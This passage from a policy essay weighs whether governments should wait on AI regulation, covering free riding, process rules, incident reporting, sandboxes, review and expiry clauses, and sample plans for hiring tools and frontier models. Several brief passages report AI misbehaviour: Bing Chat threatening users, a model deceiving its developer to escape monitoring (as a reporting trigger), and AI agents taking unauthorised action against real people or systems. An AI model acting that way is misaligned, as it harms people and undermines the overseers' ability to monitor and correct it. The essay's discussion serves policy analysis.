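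Fairness also looks different when many policies are considered together. Britain opened the first regulatory sandbox, and dozens of countries copied it without paying Britain. Other governments learned from Sweden's share tax how investors avoid a badly designed one. A country that goes first on financial technology and waits on AI may be doing its share, but a country that always waits is harder to defend.

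Fairness also depends on wealth. Nigeria's legislators had to limit their study of foreign information laws because they lacked money, and a country in that position can't be expected to pay for a large AI inspectorate so that richer countries can learn from it. Going first may be especially risky for a poor country if it would struggle to replace a failed law. Countries such as Britain, Canada and Australia have universities, statistical offices and experienced regulators, so they can't blame a lack of resources if they learn from others and offer no lessons in return.

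The people who lose most from waiting may live in the country that waits. If it postpones a law on hiring tools, the applicants whom the tools wrongly reject in the meantime become something like the untreated patients in a medical trial, except that the applicants never agreed to the risk.

That comparison has limits. Governments make most decisions without asking every affected person, and an early adopter doesn't get individual consent from the workers and companies that a bad rule will hurt. Voters can remove a government that acts early or one that waits, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't easily vote in protest. A government that leaves them unprotected to gain information owes them at least an honest explanation, and it has less excuse for waiting if it isn't collecting that information.

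If every country waits, none can be accused of free riding, because there is no trial for anyone to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when nobody contributes to a shared good, it is hard to say who has treated whom unfairly, even if the result is a catastrophe for all. Governments would then have little reason to blame one another, but their residents could still complain that nobody had tried to protect them.

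### What a waiting state might owe

In the two-state example, a fair arrangement could be for the waiting state to pay half the cost of the trial. The state that tries alone expects 0.2 and the state that waits expects 0.5, so splitting the cost would give each 0.35. A state that knew it would have to pay might decide to try as well, since it would then expect 0.45.

Governments can't price a real AI law so precisely, and few voters would want to pay the EU for one. A waiting state can more easily contribute in kind. It is hard to call such a contribution a debt while no scheme requires it, but it answers the complaint that a rich country takes without giving, and it usually improves the waiting country's own evidence.

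**Publishing data** is probably the cheapest contribution. An early adopter can't observe what would have happened without its law, so it needs figures from places that don't have one. A waiting government could publish how often hiring tools reject qualified applicants, or how many serious AI incidents its hospitals record. Even an imperfect comparison is better than none. Governments also need somewhere to find one another's results. Strumpf describes a centre run by the National Governors Association that collected and shared evaluations of state policies. A similar centre for AI laws would cost little compared with the laws themselves.

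**Funding evaluation abroad** would support the part of a trial that early adopters tend to neglect. New York City passed a law on hiring tools without producing the data needed to show whether hiring became fairer. Another government could pay independent researchers to collect such data in return for the right to use and publish it. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, describe an American precedent from farming. After dust storms stripped away topsoil, the federal government built rural research stations and tested ways of conserving soil. The programme later grew to involve states and local bodies, and has produced hundreds of scientific papers. Individual states would have had less reason to pay for research whose results farmers in any state could use.

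A foreign government that sponsors a study of a rival's AI law may have an interest in the result. If it hopes to attract AI companies, it might prefer a study that measures the law's costs more carefully than its benefits. Both governments should therefore agree in advance on what researchers will measure, and let them publish whatever they find.

**Trying a different rule** contributes more but also costs more. A government that shares the aim of New York City's law could send inspectors to employers instead of relying on complaints, and publish what they find. It could start in a few areas. Cai and Treisman cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 British pilot schemes in the previous five years, including payments to keep teenagers in school in 15 areas. Britain could test a rule on AI in public services the same way while it waits for evidence about broader laws.

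Other countries learn little from a rule that repeats California's law. They also can't use the results of a rule that depends on institutions found nowhere else, and such a rule gives companies yet another set of requirements to meet. The most useful trial would probably keep an existing law's definitions and reporting forms and change one important feature, such as who carries out the inspections. Companies could then reuse most of their compliance work, and researchers would have a better chance of finding out whether that feature made the difference.

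## How can a regulator wait without merely doing nothing?

Calls for more evidence have often delayed regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also cite a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. In both debates, industry promoted research that cast doubt on the danger and then argued that the evidence was too weak to act on.

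They also argue, more originally, that waiting can itself keep evidence from coming out, because AI companies hold much of it. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent could use the document in court. A government that waits for evidence before requiring any disclosure may therefore not get it, because companies have good reason not to put it in writing.

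Casper and colleagues separate *substantive rules*, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process rules*, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner.

They list 15 process goals that would produce evidence:

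- One concerns institutions: a public institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems.
- Nine concern documentation. Developers would register their most advanced models, describe them, assess their risks, have outsiders assess them too, and plan how to reduce those risks. They would also report on use after release and record their security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures.
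- Two concern accountability. Authorities would see these documents in full and the public would see edited versions, and courts could compare a developer's documents with its competitors'.
- The remaining three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting.

The table counts how many of the 15 goals each jurisdiction had met by February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed |
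|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Britain and Canada, two of the governments that have waited longest, each had an institute but nothing else on the list. Part of the EU's lead comes from duties that companies did not yet have to meet. The American figure predates California's SB 53.

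### Is a demand for evidence bad faith?

Asking for more evidence need not be a way to avoid acting. Frances Kelsey insisted on more evidence at the FDA, and her demand kept thalidomide off the American market. The authorities who worried about oxygen on steam trains would also have done better with more evidence. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues uses the history of the oil and tobacco industries as a warning, but expressly declines to attribute those industries' motives to AI companies.

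Casper and colleagues accept some of this. They warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp, but they also complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had business ties that it did not list. Such ties are a reason to check an argument, but they don't refute it. A more revealing test is whether people who want better evidence also support rules that would produce it.

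They are less convincing about the burden of these duties. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true of one registration form but is less obviously true of fifteen duties in dozens of countries. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, which is a good argument for limiting the duties to those developers.

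### Keeping the evidence coming

*The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (Ahern, 2025) counts a passive "wait and see" policy as a form of under-regulation. A government can wait more actively in several ways.

Incident reporting is probably the most useful measure for a regulator to have in place while it waits. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, explain that for a reporting duty to work, it needs an office to report to, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. They studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, Britain and Japan, and found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, only three of which had both a deadline and a penalty.

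What a government learns from incident reports depends on which events must be reported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act mainly requires reports of harm that has already happened. Developers have ten days to report a death and two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California also requires reports of some events that hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. No widely used system collects reports of near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries do this routinely.

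Companies have to pay staff to sort real incidents from false alarms, and the government needs people who can interpret the reports. Incident totals can still mislead. The public AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but people also used AI more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends estimating use and harm separately. Slow harms rarely appear in incident reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. A government needs surveys to find such harms.

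A country can save time by using a reporting system it already has. India's computer emergency team, for example, added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. But Schwab and colleagues warn that a reused system usually keeps its original reporting triggers, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may go unreported.

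Disclosure duties make developers write down what they know before anything goes wrong. Complying takes mostly staff time, but the duties fail if the documents don't reach anyone who can use them. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Voluntary disclosure is weaker still, because companies can withdraw. The social network X left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023, according to the OECD's *Regulating for the future*.

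While it waits, a regulator can use a technical evaluation body to produce its own evidence. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen events, in ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or systems. Studying foreign laws would not have revealed this. Such a body needs access to models, as well as specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The British institute tests what developers choose to submit. In Schwab and colleagues' study, eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

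Most sandboxes test products, but a waiting government learns more from one that tests a rule. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recently gathered companies that plan to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) explains that the companies tried out proposed requirements to see how these would work in practice. A labour ministry could similarly ask ten employers to follow a draft law on hiring tools for six months. In Colombia, a sandbox for AI and privacy helped the data protection authority write its first official guidance on the subject.

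Sandboxes take a lot of staff time for each company, and the companies that volunteer may be unusually careful. Sandboxes can also become a way to escape regulation. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* argues that a bill in the US Congress would allow this by creating a mechanism for broad federal deregulation. A fixed end date and a published report of the results would reduce that danger.

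Relying on another regulator's assessment is the cheapest of these tools, and it works fairly well for medicines. A country could accept a foreign institute's safety tests and spend its own money on what those tests leave out, such as the local language. As with medicines, the foreign institute must have done its own testing, and it must have tested the same version that the country will use.

### Making an early rule easier to correct

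A government that adopts a rule before it has enough evidence can write the law so that it is easier to correct later.

A *review clause* requires the government to evaluate a law by a certain date. It requires little work beyond the evaluation, but the law stays the same if ministers ignore the result. The OECD describes a "regulate-and-forget" habit among regulators and finds that its members still lag in evaluating rules after adopting them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest mark to laws that also require a review when specific technological advances occur. This suits AI better than a date alone.

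An *expiry date*, or sunset clause, ends a law unless parliament renews it. This prevents a useless law from surviving through neglect, but neglect can also let a good law lapse. Companies may delay compliance in the hope that the law will expire.

Under *staged application*, the cheap or urgent duties take effect first and the expensive ones later, as in the AI Act. Officials can use what they learn from the early stages to correct the later ones. In the meantime, people go without the later protections, and companies have time to lobby for further delay.

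In the worked example, a lot depends on what happens if parliament does nothing. Suppose evidence arrives after two years, but there is an even chance that parliament is too busy or divided to respond. The table gives the average value over ten years of the promising rule (0.6 chance of being good) and the doubtful one (0.4 chance).

| Arrangement | If parliament does nothing after two years | Promising rule | Doubtful rule |
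|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now with a review clause | The rule stays | 40.8 | 11.2 |
| Adopt now with an expiry date | The rule lapses | 29.6 | 14.4 |
| Wait | There is no rule | 24 | 16 |
| Pass now, to start in two years unless cancelled | The rule starts | 35.2 | 12.8 |

For the promising rule, an even chance that Parliament makes no decision cuts the value of waiting from 48 units to 24, less than the 28 from adopting a permanent rule at once. Waiting is better only if the chance of a decision is above about 58 percent. If the rule starts automatically when Parliament doesn't decide, waiting is worth 35.2 units at the same even odds. The doubtful rule needs the opposite default, because a rule that would probably do harm should not start or continue unless Parliament decides that it should.

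All these devices make the law less predictable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and therefore a less stable legal environment. A government can limit the problem by stating in advance which parts of a law it may change and when.

### A plan for hiring tools

Suppose a mid-sized country has a discrimination law and a labour inspectorate but no AI law and no frontier developer. In January 2027 its government publishes a plan with separate parts for hiring tools and frontier models.

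The labour ministry watches three foreign laws to learn which rule for hiring tools reduces wrongful rejections at a cost employers can bear. New York City's law should show whether employers carry out audits once inspectors check for them. Colorado's narrowed law should show which duties companies can tolerate. The EU's high-risk duties, which apply from December 2027, should show how much compliance costs and whether the authorities are ready to enforce them.

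The ministry also collects figures at home from the first year. It surveys large employers to find out how many use such tools and compares how often the tools select applicants of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups. Recruiters recheck a random sample of applications to estimate how many rejections were wrong. They would need about 7,800 applications from before a rule and another 7,800 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 6 wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants, at the usual standard of statistical significance.

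Under the plan, Parliament decides by 30 June 2029, using evidence available at the end of March, when companies will have been subject to the EU's duties for sixteen months. That is long enough to learn about costs and enforcement but not about most effects, so Parliament decides without waiting to learn about those.

In 2027 parliament also passes a short law that takes effect in January 2030 unless parliament replaces it first. It would require employers with more than 250 staff to declare whether they use a hiring tool, tell applicants about it, and show inspectors any test results. Compulsory audits cost more and their benefits are less certain, so they start only if parliament votes for them.

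| Evidence by March 2029 | Decision |
|---|---|
| Audits abroad reduce wrongful rejections at a bearable cost | Add compulsory audits |
| Employers abroad comply, but the effect on fairness is unknown | Start the default law and try audits in two regions |
| Employers abroad mostly ignore the law | Start the default law and hire more inspectors |
| The evidence is missing, or the EU postpones again | Start the default law |

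Parliament may extend the deadline once, by six months, if the government publishes its reason. The plan could still go wrong if the default law is too weak or if companies start using AI agents that its definition doesn't cover. The yearly survey should reveal the second problem before 2029.

### A plan for frontier models

Here the country adopts reporting duties in 2027 without waiting. The law covers any developer that sells its model in the country and already has to report incidents under EU or Californian law. This avoids inventing another definition when existing thresholds already differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and two further conditions must hold. A regulator can add or remove models by order, so that foreign legislators don't control the law's scope entirely.

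Developers send the national cybersecurity agency a copy of each incident report they file in the EU or California. They also report any serious harm to people in the country, normally within 15 days, but within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The agency can fine a developer that doesn't report, and it publishes a yearly summary.

British ministers' objection to acting alone applies here too, but a developer gains little by withholding its models from a country just to avoid sending it a copy of a report. Developers would be more likely to withhold models if the country required its own tests before release, which is one reason to hold such requirements in reserve.

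The law therefore includes stronger duties that begin only under stated conditions. A government can bind itself this way, as developers already do through what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls *if-then commitments*. For instance, a developer may promise to add specified safeguards if its model turns out to give novices meaningful help with making a biological weapon.

| If | Then |
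|---|---|
| The national testing team or a trusted foreign institute finds that a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon | The developer must prove its safeguards before offering the next version in the country |
| A model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated hospital network without human help | Hospitals and utilities must meet stricter security rules within six months |
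| A developer hides a serious incident or refuses a test | The regulator can demand access to its models and records |
| The EU and two other large markets require independent tests before release | The country requires them too and accepts the same results |

The first two conditions concern what a model can do, because acting only after harm occurs would be too late for a model that anyone can download. The last condition means waiting for competitors, and the plan says so openly.

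Triggers fail if nobody runs the tests, or if ministers can argue about what a result means. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the provisions they studied specify a test but not what counts as failing it. The plan therefore sets a pass mark for each test, and the testing team revises the tests every year. Once the team reports that a condition holds, the minister has 60 days to bring the new duty into force or explain to parliament why not. The legal power to do this must already exist, or the trigger would only start a debate about a new bill.

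### When waiting has become inaction

A slipping date is the easiest sign of inaction to notice. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) described Britain's frontier AI bill as expected "in the coming weeks". By December 2026 there was still no bill. One postponement proves little. The EU also delayed its high-risk duties, but it named the missing standards and set new dates. A delay is more worrying when a government sets no new date, or sets one without saying what it expects to learn by then.

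Another bad sign is that nobody is collecting data. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Anyone can check whether a regulator is collecting data by asking for last year's figures. If a labour ministry has waited two years and can't say roughly how many employers use AI hiring tools, it has not been preparing to make a decision about them.

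A government can also wait indefinitely if it keeps changing the question it wants answered. In early 2024 British ministers were waiting to understand the risks. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that existing rules might not always be enough as AI advanced, but gave no condition for adding new ones, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). By December the concern was access to foreign models. Each concern is reasonable, but evidence that settles one does little to settle the next.

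Sometimes the question should change, as it did for the EU when ChatGPT appeared. The government should then publish the new question, say which of its evidence is still relevant, and keep the old deadline for every decision the change doesn't affect. For example, it shouldn't postpone a decision on hiring tools because of new doubts about frontier models.
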